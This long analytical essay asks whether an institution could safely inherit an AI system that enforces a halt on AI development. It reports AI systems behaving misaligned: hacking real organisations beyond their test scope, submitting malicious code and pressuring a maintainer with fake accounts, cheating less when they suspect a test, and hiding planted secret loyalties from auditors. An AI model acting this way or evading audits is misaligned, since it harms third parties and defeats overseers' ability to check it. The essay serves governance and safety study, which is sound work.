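They begin with how a regime could store its values. Writing preserves some of what people wanted, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a new technology. A regime with AGI could store an entire mind that had spent a long time learning what the founders wanted, including in awkward cases. Copying errors need not accumulate. Suppose each stored copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of getting a particular digit wrong, and the regime uses the majority value. With three copies, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 cases. With five it is wrong about once in 100,000, and with nine about once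 in 80 million. Error-correcting codes can do this with much less storage, and keeping copies in many places protects against fires and earthquakes.

Stored values have no effect unless somebody acts on them, and human staff have aims of their own. Soldiers may refuse to fire and officials may leak documents. A regime could replace them with AI trained to share its goals. It would need to solve only a relatively easy version of the alignment problem, because AI of about human ability would be enough. Having banned rival systems, it could also use slow and expensive methods to check its own. The AI's values would not have to match the founders' exactly. Finnveden and his colleagues give the example of a system that prevents the use of weapons of mass destruction, a job much like enforcing a halt on AI development. Such a system could judge a few odd cases differently from its makers as long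 as it stopped every clear violation.

Error correction doesn't stop a mind from changing as it learns, and AI staff would have to learn about a changing world. The regime could deal with this by keeping the original version and starting a fresh copy for each difficult question. To reduce the influence of whoever presents the question, it could brief several copies separately, give them the arguments in different orders and have them compare conclusions. It could also reset routine staff often to a tested state, and have less experienced copies supervise those that had learned more. If some argument still changed the copies' goals, a sufficiently worried regime could forbid that argument or, in the extreme case, end philosophy and technological progress.

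According to the last part of the argument, a regime that already dominated the world's economy and armed forces could withstand outside opponents, because it could make far more loyal AI workers than they could and keep spares of everything it needed. It would have to stop people from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building an equally strong institution or settling space beyond its reach. It might also have to forbid AI more capable than its own, since its supervisors could not follow what such an AI was doing. A halt on dangerous AI would already include most of that ban.

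Past regimes lacked these protections. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before foreign armies destroyed it, but a world regime would face none. Leaders also die and their successors change course, while AI can keep the same goals indefinitely. But leaders' deaths may matter less than expected. Finnveden and his colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age.

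The argument assumes that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, that somebody has solved alignment, and that the institution starts with uncontested dominance and wants to keep it. If so, Finnveden and his colleagues are confident that a regime could last for millions of years on Earth, though they are less sure about alignment and preventing drift than about storage and defence. They do not claim that anyone will build such a regime, or that it would be possible as soon as AGI exists. Perhaps almost nobody would choose a goal they could never revise.

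A recipient would meet only some of these conditions on its first day. It would have the best AI, and the halt would be some evidence that the AI does what its owner wants. But an agency that gets its electricity, chips and money from member states does not dominate the world economy. It would have to use the system to become dominant, and its members would have some time to notice and object.

### AI-enforced constitutions

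The philosopher William MacAskill gives the argument a legal form in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a dominant power that wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. It would do so in four steps:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means to enforce the constitution, for example by designing all military and police robots to obey the constitution and to accept the AGI's rulings on unclear points.
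3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in several places.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that the AIs now doing the work have kept their goals.

MacAskill's shorter account for Forethought, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, two framers of the United States Constitution, and treating their opinions as decisive. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's military and police AI would obey it. The method could even hold a recipient to the terms of a handover if the drafters had foreseen the important cases, but otherwise it would preserve their mistakes.

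MacAskill adds that worldwide institutions may last longer than national ones because they have no competitors. A reader of the shorter account objected that several undying institutions with conflicting values might fight and evolve without ever reaching a stable state. That objection is reasonable for a world with many powerful AI systems, but weak if one recipient holds the only such system.

Temporary control could become permanent. MacAskill describes leaders who can expect to stay in power for ten years, use that time to secure another 20, and then use the 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether they succeed depends on how quickly their risk of losing power falls. If the risk stays at 10 per cent in each period, they have a 59 per cent chance of still ruling after five periods, or 310 years, and will almost certainly fall eventually. If they halve the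 risk each period, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, their chance of still ruling is 82 per cent after five periods and never drops below about 81 per cent. An enforcing system would help reduce the risk, because its owner could see opponents organising and keep them from getting their own AI.

### Lawful leaders and loyal machines

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar studied how a small group could use AI to seize a state. One danger they describe is secret loyalty, where an AI system secretly serves someone other than its declared owner. This would matter mainly if the outgoing holder were dishonest. Two other dangers could arise even if the handover were honest and the recipient's leaders held office lawfully.

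One danger is that leaders replace their staff with AI that is loyal to them personally. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse orders. Loyal AI would remove this limit, and leaders have respectable reasons to ask for it. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so it seems natural for military robots to obey that person. Developers may train a robot to follow both the law and the commander without settling which comes first. Such a rule is hard to write for a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal, and in an emergency there may be little time to try.

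The other is exclusive access to superior AI. A few leaders might keep the strongest system to themselves, citing security, then use it to plan campaigns, find gaps in the law, influence the public and outmanoeuvre anybody who tried to restrain them. They could do this without robots. They might also conceal from legislators and auditors how capable the system was.

In an interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* to describe a military coup as an attempt to convince every soldier that all the others have already accepted it. This is why plotters seize radio stations, and why a tenth of an army can succeed even when the rest would have preferred the old government. Established democracies resist such coups well because soldiers expect one another to stay loyal. They are more vulnerable to an executive coup, in which an elected leader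 gradually takes over the courts and the legislature. Davidson's main example was Venezuela, which was a democracy for decades before it became authoritarian.

A regime that seizes power in a coup can still lose it later if the rest of society will not cooperate. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it returned power to a more democratic one. He argued that a regime with enough capable AI could replace the people who refused to work for it.

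### Would the same dangers apply to a world institution?

Unlike the states in this research, an international agency has no population to tax and may have no army. Its host country's police could enter its headquarters, and several of its members may have nuclear weapons. A director who took control of the agency would not gain control of any state. At first, then, the agency would have less independent power than a national government with the same AI.

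The institution would also have fewer defences against its own leaders. Davidson and his colleagues propose defences against coups that rely on legislatures, courts, competing AI developers and soldiers with a tradition of loyalty to the constitution, and they say these proposals are specific to democracies. A new agency would have no such traditions, and a halt would leave no competing developer to check its system. Davidson and his colleagues advise governments to avoid putting all advanced AI development into one project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. A halt might be such a case, but a single project would still be hard to audit, because nobody outside it would have comparable AI or expertise.

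The logic of Singh's book could apply to governments as well as soldiers. Suppose a director announces that the system will now disable the chips of any country that withholds its contribution to the budget. Each member might resist if the others did, but a country that resisted alone would suffer heavy losses. The director could use the agency's intelligence and its powers of persuasion to convince each government that the rest had given in.

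Forethought argues that an AGI project under several governments is less likely to become an autocracy than one under a single government, because the others can oppose a member that turns authoritarian. It prefers a coalition of democracies to a body that includes every country. In a survey of people in 24 countries, 64 per cent thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join such a project.

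The same breadth weakens outside checks. If one country led in AI, others could threaten war or withhold parts for making chips until it shared the weights. A coalition that contained the leading military powers and the whole chip supply chain would have much less to fear from such threats. Almost all the restraint on it would have to come from its own members, and they could restrain it only if they could stop the system as well as vote against the director.

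On balance, exclusive access is more dangerous in a world institution under a halt than in an ordinary state, because competitors may not catch up. The danger from loyal AI staff depends more on how the agency is designed. If the agency can only find computing clusters and ask governments to close them, a disloyal director has limited means of seizing power. If it owns robots and can enter any country, the research on coups applies with few changes.

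### Does it matter who does the enforcing?

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that who enforces a halt matters even before they act. If a laboratory announces that it will burn everyone else's GPUs, its rivals will race to act first. The laboratory will also have to hire people willing to destroy other companies' property and violate national borders, and its own chief executive might reasonably fear them. Critch preferred a shared approach, such as an "AI immune system" in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. One group might design the emitters while others install them in different jurisdictions.

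Yudkowsky replied by asking how the "world global dictatorship" that operated the emitters would monitor every computer, what violence it would use against countries that refused, who would control its drones and whether it would stay friendly to its citizens. He explained that he had used the example of burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening any effective measure would be, and that Critch's version sounded gentler because it was vague.

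Another commenter asked what would happen if a system in the United States detected a rogue AI in China or Russia, and how often it would fire by mistake. Another argued that software that could recognise new kinds of AI would need constant updates, and that each update would give attackers a way in. An engineer suggested limiting the damage with monitoring computers that could send only alerts in a fixed format, for people to review before anything happened. An institution that inherited the system would also inherit these weaknesses, and anyone who hacked the system would gain the institution's power without its legal restraints.

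Yudkowsky's reply shows that building a system jointly doesn't make it less powerful. If twenty governments build the emitters and one office can fire them all, that office has the power he was worried about. Critch's proposal avoids this only if each jurisdiction keeps control of its own emitters. His point about fear also applies to the choice of recipient. Forethought expects that if a project might become a world government, countries outside it would be tempted to steal its weights, take risks with safety or attack it. It therefore recommends giving those countries large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. Announcing that one body would inherit the enforcing system could provoke the same reactions just before the handover, when the halt may be weakest.

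Supporters of inheritance can still answer these objections. In the same discussion, a commenter distinguished a choice that is less likely to cause a disaster from one that is less likely to be followed by a disaster. Declining the system is safe in the first sense, because the recipient cannot abuse a system it doesn't have, but a reckless laboratory could then destroy the world.

### Can a legitimate recipient stay legitimate?

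A fair election or a widely ratified treaty can show that an institution deserves power at the time it receives it, but neither controls who will lead the institution later. Suppose leadership has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of passing to somebody who would abuse the system. The chance of this happening at least once is 5 per cent over ten years, 22 per cent over 50 and 39 per cent over a century. Even one such leader might do lasting harm, because the system could help that leader prevent the next change of leadership.

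Putting several governments in charge lowers the risk that the system ends up under authoritarian control. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill argues that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian but that a whole coalition is unlikely to. If each of five members independently has a 20 per cent chance, all five will turn authoritarian in one case in 3,125, and at least three, enough for a majority, will in about 6 per cent of cases. The real chances are probably not independent, since the same war or economic crisis could affect every member.

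Good intentions may not prevent entrenchment either. MacAskill notes that leaders who believe in their values have a reason to protect them, and may think it reckless to leave open the possibility of a fascist successor. The directors of the institution that inherits the system could postpone elections to protect the halt because they believe, perhaps correctly, that their opponents would end it too soon.

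Forethought recommends an interim arrangement that the members must renegotiate after a fixed number of years, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. This would let people design the permanent institution when they knew more. The voting rules would need care, because a country could gain control by rapidly creating digital citizens if votes followed population, while fixed shares could become badly out of proportion. Members would also have to be able to enforce the renegotiation deadline against an institution that controlled the AI system that enforces the halt.

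A legitimate recipient therefore reduces the danger at first and probably delays it. The delay may be enough if the halt lasts ten years and the members can then shut the system down. It is much less reassuring if nobody knows when the halt will end.

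## Can the system be made to obey its new owner and do nothing but enforce the halt?

A legitimate recipient gains little from taking over the system if someone else can still command it. The outgoing holder designed and trained the system and knows it better than anyone, so they may still be able to command it after signing it over. The recipient therefore needs the system to ignore its former commanders completely, and the rest of the world needs it to refuse any order from its new commanders that is unrelated to the halt.

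### A change of command, step by step

Suppose a company hands a working system, weights included, to a treaty agency. The system would probably recognise orders by digital signature. A commander signs each order with a secret key, and the system checks the signature against a matching public key that it stores. To change commanders, the engineers would first replace the stored key with the agency's public key. The agency must create its new secret key on its own equipment, because the company could keep a copy of any key it made. The engineers must also find every other key the system accepts, such as emergency keys and keys that approve software updates. Anyone who can install an update can change the list of accepted commanders, so an overlooked update key would leave the company in control.

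The timing of the handover also matters, because nobody can command the system if the old key stops working before the new one starts, and both the company and the new owner can if the keys overlap. The parties could require both signatures for the first few weeks, so that the company could block an order but could not give one alone.

Next, the agency has to change the system's goals. It can rewrite the instructions the model reads before it starts work, which takes minutes and leaves a text that anyone can check. But a model trained for years to do what the company's executives wanted may go on serving their preferences under new instructions. Retraining changes the weights themselves, so it can change habits that new instructions do not. At first, though, only the company's engineers will know how to retrain the system, and they could add behavior of their own choosing while they work.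 Retraining can also damage useful abilities, so the agency would have to check that the system can still find hidden clusters.

The agency then removes the company's access by closing accounts, remote maintenance links and building passes. A less obvious route is through the surveillance feeds. Someone who controls one can influence the system without giving it orders, since deleting a data centre from the electricity records may keep the system from ever checking it. The agency may also have to hire the company's staff, and each of them would be another possible route.

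The next step is to search for leftover copies. A copy of the weights without command keys can't disable anyone's chips, but it is still a very capable AI. The company's engineers could also use it to practise deceiving the real system, trying thousands of messages on the copy until one worked and then sending that one. Retraining the real system makes the old copy a less accurate guide to it, but proving that no copy remains is a much harder problem, and dismantling the system would face the same problem.

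Finally, the agency tests the result. It sends orders signed with the old keys and confirms that the system rejects them, then signs orders with the new keys to shut the system down and restart it. These tests find careless mistakes well but are worse at finding a fault that somebody designed to appear only in circumstances the testers did not think of.

The outgoing holder stays in control if any one step fails. If each of the four steps before testing has a 95 per cent chance of success, and the chances are independent, all four succeed in only 81 per cent of cases. An honest holder can improve these odds a great deal by listing its own emergency keys and backups, so the procedure works best when the recipient has the least to fear from the outgoing holder.

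### The dilemma of obedience

Even with every key replaced, the designers must decide how readily the system should accept its next change of command. If it obeys whoever holds the keys, a thief or a general who has arrested the keyholders can take control of it, but if it resists new commanders, it may refuse a lawful handover. Goertzel's Nanny is close to the resistant extreme because it has a strong inhibition against changing its goals.

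To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose that over several decades the system receives one genuine transfer order and 20 false ones, some forged and some signed under threat. A lenient check accepts 99 per cent of genuine orders and 2 per cent of false ones. The lawful handover will almost certainly succeed, but there is a 33 per cent chance that at least one false order will also succeed. A stricter check accepts only 0.1 per cent of false orders, which reduces that chance to 2 per cent. But if it also rejects a fifth of genuine orders, there is a 20 per cent chance that the lawful recipient will be unable to command the system.

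Better cryptography would stop most forgeries without making lawful transfers harder. It would not help with a genuine signature given at gunpoint, or with two rival councils that each claim to be the agency's lawful government. To handle those cases, the system would have to judge who has the right to command it, and its judgment could then decide a constitutional dispute.

Anthropic attempts a middle course in its constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how the company wants its AI models to behave. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should not undermine legitimate human oversight. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has compromised its normal chain of authority, for example by stealing its weights, it should withdraw its help and become passive. The same applies if Anthropic itself engages in extreme misconduct through its official processes. Even then, Claude should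 not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown.

Passivity is a sensible response for a stolen assistant, because the thief gets little use from it, but in an enforcing system it would suspend the halt. Someone who wanted to train a dangerous AI could then stop enforcement without capturing the system, by convincing it that its commanders had been overthrown. A modified rule might have the system keep existing blocks in place, report new violations to every member government, and take no new action until its proper holders restored command. That would be tolerable while breakout time was several months, but not if a hidden cluster could finish in 13 hours.

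The ban on resisting retraining also has a drawback: a thief who has the weights and the right equipment could train the passivity away. The ban is still justified because nobody can yet verify an AI's values well enough to let it defend them. A system that resisted correction would protect its developers' mistakes along with their good intentions. Guards and locks therefore have to keep thieves away from the weights, whatever character the system has.

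### Secret loyalties

Even a correctly executed change of command can fail if the system is secretly loyal to the outgoing holder or a third party. Such a loyalty may be harder to find than the password override that Goertzel considered, because it needs no separate password or piece of code. Engineers can't detect it by reading the model's weights the way they read the code of ordinary software.

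An AI system can also pass its loyalties on to its successors. Forethought describes a chief executive who replaces human engineers with obedient AI, then tells it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to the executive. That generation does the same to the one after it, and no other human needs to know. If a recipient used the inherited system to help design its successor, the former holder's influence could remain after the original was deleted. Several governments could build a replacement together, but they would avoid this problem only if they didn't use the old system to build it.

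Forethought recommends that AI developers let auditors examine the model, its training data and the code that trained it. It also wants AI systems that do research to refuse to help insert secret loyalties, so that a dishonest executive would need human accomplices. The new owner could ask for records showing that the outgoing holder followed such rules while it built the enforcing system.

### How often do audits find hidden behaviour?

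Researchers test audits by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and seeing whether people or AI systems that haven't been told what it is can find it. In a 2025 exercise, three of four human teams discovered that a model was secretly aiming to exploit flaws in how its developers scored it. In another, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests.

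Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator instead. They made 56 versions of an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to admit it. One behaviour was a secret loyalty to Russia, whose interests the model subtly favoured when discussing policy. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. An examination counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten guesses was right.

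Lamerton and Roger studied a narrower loyalty in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). Their models behaved like ordinary assistants except in particular circumstances, when they encouraged users to take extreme actions that would benefit one politician. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to, and in at most one in 40 similar conversations where it was not. The auditors used "black-box" methods, meaning that they studied the models' answers without looking at their internal workings.

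| Experiment | Conditions of the audit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Conversation and the most useful tool | 58.0% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Hardest group of models, average over all tools | 22.2% |
| Lamerton and Roger | Auditor doesn't know whom the model serves | 0% |
| Lamerton and Roger | Auditor knows whom the model serves | 0–17%, depending on the method and model |

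These rates are for single examinations or answers. An agency could make many attempts, but repetition would help less than the averages suggest, because some behaviours are harder to find than others. Using only conversation, the investigator in *AuditBench* identified a model's strong concern for animals in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. The scoring was also generous, because the researchers already knew which of the ten guesses was right, while a real auditor would have to investigate all ten.

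Tools that inspect a model's internal workings helped with some of the easier models but did slightly worse than plain conversation on models with stronger training against confession. In the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sometimes a tool produced the right clue but the investigator misread it. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a more capable one might do better. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely.

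One result is encouraging for a handover. Some models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally, much as a disloyal system might favour its former owner's staff. The investigator rarely noticed this in conversation. But when a tool made the models write the user's side of the dialogue, they invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two of the models.

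The recipient also has an advantage over most of Lamerton and Roger's auditors, because it has an obvious suspect in the outgoing holder. It could test the system's loyalty to that holder, compare the results with those for other people and companies, and repeat this under many different conditions. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search too expensive, but testing ten suspects under 1,000 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 200,000 conversations, which an institution that owned large data centres could probably run. The list might not include the right condition, though. The recipient could also wrongly accuse an honest company, because the tests can give false alarms. When the auditing tool already had both the politician's name and the condition, one small model with no planted loyalty gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its trials.

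A clean result should therefore lower the recipient's suspicion only a little. Suppose the recipient thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the outgoing holder planted a loyalty, and that its audit never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to 4.5 per cent if the audit would find a real loyalty 58 per cent of the time, and to 8.4 per cent if it would find one only 17 per cent of the time.

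Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI reader rate random samples of 100 training conversations for signs of trouble. Five in seven of the conversations it found most worrying were examples of the planted behaviour, and one in three were even when such examples were rarest. A single correct warning is enough to start an investigation. But the outgoing holder would have to hand over its complete training records, and the recipient would need a way to confirm that they were complete. Lamerton and Roger also warn that more sophisticated attacks might evade this check.

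Both experiments used models far weaker than an enforcing system would be, and Lamerton and Roger tried no methods that look inside a model. Each of their detection rates comes from only 30 answers, so a zero for one method on one model is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10 per cent. Five methods failed on every model, which is stronger evidence than any single zero.

### Systems that suspect a test

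Audits assume that a system behaves the same way when nobody is checking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has evidence that many current models can detect when they may be being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which, in 96 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

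A model that suspects a test can still behave normally, as Claude's constitution asks it to, but it is unclear whether Mythos 5.2 does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic judged that awareness of a test had influenced some choice by the model in 43 per cent of its automated audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. According to cheema, the company gave little or no indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

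A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a sentence stating that the task measured its behaviour. The same sentence had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of attempts without it and 53 per cent with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one environment.

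The agency's most important test would be a drill in which auditors pretend that the outgoing holder has returned and is giving orders. A disloyal system that recognised the drill would refuse those orders, just as a loyal one would. Auditors could make the drill more realistic, but an AI that compares surveillance data from around the world would be unusually hard to fool.

Reading what the system writes while it works may not solve the problem. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties of advanced models that let monitors catch bad behaviour, and found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. One reason, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is that more of a model's thinking now takes place without appearing in its written reasoning.

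Auditors could look for a hidden loyalty directly if they fully understood a model's internal mechanisms. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, once made such an understanding its main goal. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, including tools that inspect a model's internal activity for signs of trouble. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. A recipient in 2026 could use them to support its other checks, but not to certify that the system was loyal.

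### Could a treaty limit what the system does?

If the recipient has full command, the rest of the world needs some assurance that the system will enforce the halt and do nothing else. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes treaty-following agents, which are AIs that loyally carry out their owner's instructions but refuse any action that would violate a particular treaty. Governments would write the treaty with these agents in mind, and each could check that the others' agents were built to follow it.

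The agent would have to interpret the treaty whenever it acted. The article considers two ways to govern its interpretation. The agent could apply the ordinary rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which start from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Or the treaty could contain its own rules of interpretation and set up a court or arbitration panel to settle disputes. For an enforcing system, a panel would be safer, because otherwise the AI would be the only judge of its own powers.

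The article presents the idea as an extension of what developers already do when they train models to follow a written constitution. It also cites Defense Llama, a military model whose maker advertised that its training data included the laws of war, though this is not evidence that the model obeys them under pressure. The article treats technical feasibility as a condition that has yet to be established, and acknowledges that agents might exploit loopholes, whether or not their governments told them to. Governments may also object to the monitoring that would prove their agents were following the treaty, because it could reveal secrets.

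The article argues that a government using an agent should answer for what the agent does, and it rejects making the agent a legal person. This rule is hard to apply to an enforcing system because the new owner may be an international agency rather than a government. The agency's member states would then have to agree in advance on who pays for the system's mistakes.

A larger problem is that a treaty-following agent does whatever its owner asks unless the treaty forbids it, while people who fear an enforcing system want one that does nothing unless the treaty permits it. The drafters could forbid every action not on a list, but they would then have to foresee every action that enforcement might need. If violators found a new way to train models, the system might be unable to stop them until the members negotiated an amendment.

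### A request for political allies

The wording matters a great deal. For example, a system that is allowed to block any training run above the legal limit might block one, and the agency's director might then ask it to identify the political allies of its organisers.

If the treaty only bans dangerous training, the request doesn't violate it and the system complies. If the treaty also forbids political surveillance, the system refuses, but the director can reword the request, for example by asking for everyone who could help the organisers start again. That is partly enforcement, because whoever paid for the chips may pay for more, but that person may also lead an opposition party.

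A narrower rule would let the system name people only if it had evidence that they supplied chips, electricity, money or technical work to this run. It could then name the party leader as a financier but not list the party's other members. The director might respond by splitting his request so that no single answer would look improper. He could ask for payment records on Monday and for the organisers' contacts on Tuesday, then compare the two lists on an ordinary computer.

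The agency's members could make this harder by limiting what the system can see and send, as well as what it agrees to do. A system with no access to private messages can't reveal them, whatever its instructions. The members could also restrict it to sending names only to a court, with the evidence attached. These limits would protect privacy but weaken enforcement, because some hidden projects would be harder to find.

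How the system handles a disputed request should depend on its urgency. The system may have only hours to block the run, so it should be able to act at once and let a panel review the decision later. The director's request for a list of political allies is not urgent, so the system can refuse it until the panel has ruled without weakening the halt much.

All of this depends on who can change the treaty text the system follows, or retrain the system to interpret it differently. If the director can do either alone, he can remove the limit before he makes the request. But if the system resisted every amendment, the members couldn't correct their drafting errors, so the dilemma of obedience applies to amendments too.

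### Do current models stay within their limits?

A mandate is useful only if the system recognises when it has reached the mandate's limits. In 2026, several models failed to do this during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

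Such cases seem rare across Anthropic's work. The company searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no others as serious. But an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four, because Anthropic did not know that some of its tests had internet access. An agency checking whether its system had ever exceeded its mandate could miss cases in the same way, since it can only search the records it knows to be relevant.

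AISI found a higher rate in its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. It asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

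AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations and questioned the model about it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. It frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

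This matters for treaty-following AI because a system could explain its treaty perfectly to an examiner and still break it at work. The agency would have to test what the system does rather than rely on its account of the rules. An enforcing system would also have reason to use the excuse that a target was not real. Its operators would train it on simulated violations and run regular drills, so it would often be right to think so. If it were wrong once, it might attack a real company's computers or ignore a real violation that it took for a drill.

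These tests involved requests for hacking and left out the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public models, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would see such behaviour. The test conditions are closer to those of an enforcing system, which would need permission to break into other people's computers. Physical and technical limits outside the model would reduce the danger. If the switches on AI chips accept only a shutdown command for registered clusters, a system that misjudges its mandate can't use them to disable a power grid. The agency could not limit a general ability to hack in the same way.

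### Would the recipient command the system or merely own it?

A recipient may hold every key to an obedient system and still have little influence on what happens. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo (2026) distinguishes between giving AI power by handing over trust and by handing over decisions. People hand over trust when they put an AI in a position where it could betray them and they could not stop it. They hand over decisions when the AI makes the important choices in practice, even if a person formally approves each one.

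Kokotajlo compares handing over decisions to a child king trusting his Grand Vizier. The king's word is law, but to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour, one should study the vizier. A newly appointed director could easily be in the king's position. The outgoing holder's staff built the system and learned from experience when to doubt it, while the director receives it in working order with a long record of success. The director may need years to learn to command the system, even though ownership can change in a day.

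An institution that inherits an enforcing system would almost certainly have to trust it, because a system that can find and stop any project on Earth could probably stop its owner from switching it off. Kokotajlo thinks giving an AI this much trust may sometimes be justified, for example if the United States and China can't rely on each other's promises but can both rely on an AI to enforce them. But nobody could correct the arrangement if the AI turned out to be untrustworthy, and the audit results give little reason to be confident that anyone would know beforehand.

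Whether the recipient also hands over decisions depends partly on workload. If the system reports 400 suspicious clusters a day and a duty officer works eight hours, the officer has 72 seconds for each report and can do little except agree. As breakout time shrinks, the agency will have more reason to let the system act first. Kokotajlo expects powerful institutions to hand over trust too early and decisions too late, keeping people in the process after they have stopped being useful. An agency that did both would be exposed to betrayal and slow to act.

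In the discussion below the post, one critic called the idea of handing over trust slippery, because a company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, yet nobody says that the shareholders have handed over trust to them. The critic preferred to ask how much oversight exists and how far power is concentrated in one AI. This objection is weaker for an enforcing system than it would be elsewhere, because employees would have to conspire with one another, whereas copies of a single AI already share the same goals and faults.

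Another commenter suggested a third kind of handover, in which leaders make their own decisions but get all their information from the AI. This may be the most likely kind after an inheritance. The director could reject any proposal, but the system would supply the evidence of a violation, the estimate of how soon the violation would become dangerous, and the list of possible responses. A director with no other source would find it hard to disagree.

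The agency could measure how much command it has over the system by having an independent team insert deliberately wrong recommendations among the real ones, with a safeguard to keep anyone from carrying them out. The rejection rate for real recommendations is not enough, because a low rate may mean either that the system is good or that the reviewers are passive. If the reviewers caught 35 of 40 planted errors, their approval of other recommendations would be evidence that they had checked them. If they caught only five, the system would be making the decisions, and the agency would need fewer reports, more reviewers or its own field inspectors before it could claim to be in command.

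## Can several holders share the system so that none can use it alone?

A director with real control of the system can misuse it, so an agency's members may prefer that nobody can control it alone. They could share the system by giving each holder a copy, or by dividing a key or the work among the holders. These methods have very different effects on the risk of abuse.

If five governments each get a complete working copy, they might deter one another, but each can act without the others' permission. Suppose each government has an independent 10 per cent chance of coming under leaders who would misuse the system. The chance of misuse by at least one government rises from 10 per cent with one copy to 41 per cent with five and 88 per cent with 20. Thieves would also have more places to steal from. And because each copy is meant to stop AI that its owner considers dangerous, the copies might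 attack one another.

Holders can instead each keep part of the key to a single system. The system acts only when enough of them agree, so a corrupt government needs accomplices. With a shared key, adding holders can reduce the risk, as long as the number who must agree rises too.

The parties can also divide the work. An inspectorate could run the AI that searches sales and electricity records, a council of governments could decide how to respond to its reports, and national police could carry out the decisions, so the inspectorate couldn't shut anything down and the police wouldn't choose the targets. But these bodies have to rely on one another's honesty. A corrupt inspectorate could invent evidence against an opposition party's data centre, and an honest council might order honest police to close it. If each body independently has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, there is only a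 one in 1,000 chance that all three are corrupt, but a one in ten chance that the inspectorate is. Enforcement also fails if any of the three stops working, which happens 27 per cent of the time if each is independently out of action 10 per cent of the time.

An agency can combine the last two methods. It could run two inspectorates with separate data, require a threshold vote in the council, and let police from several countries act. Either inspectorate should be able to raise an alarm alone, because a false alarm at that stage does much less harm than a missed project.

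### How to split a key

Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) gives a simple method for splitting a key. It starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock a cabinet so that it opens only when at least six of them are present. Doing this with ordinary padlocks would take 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist, whereas Shamir's method gives each person a single number.

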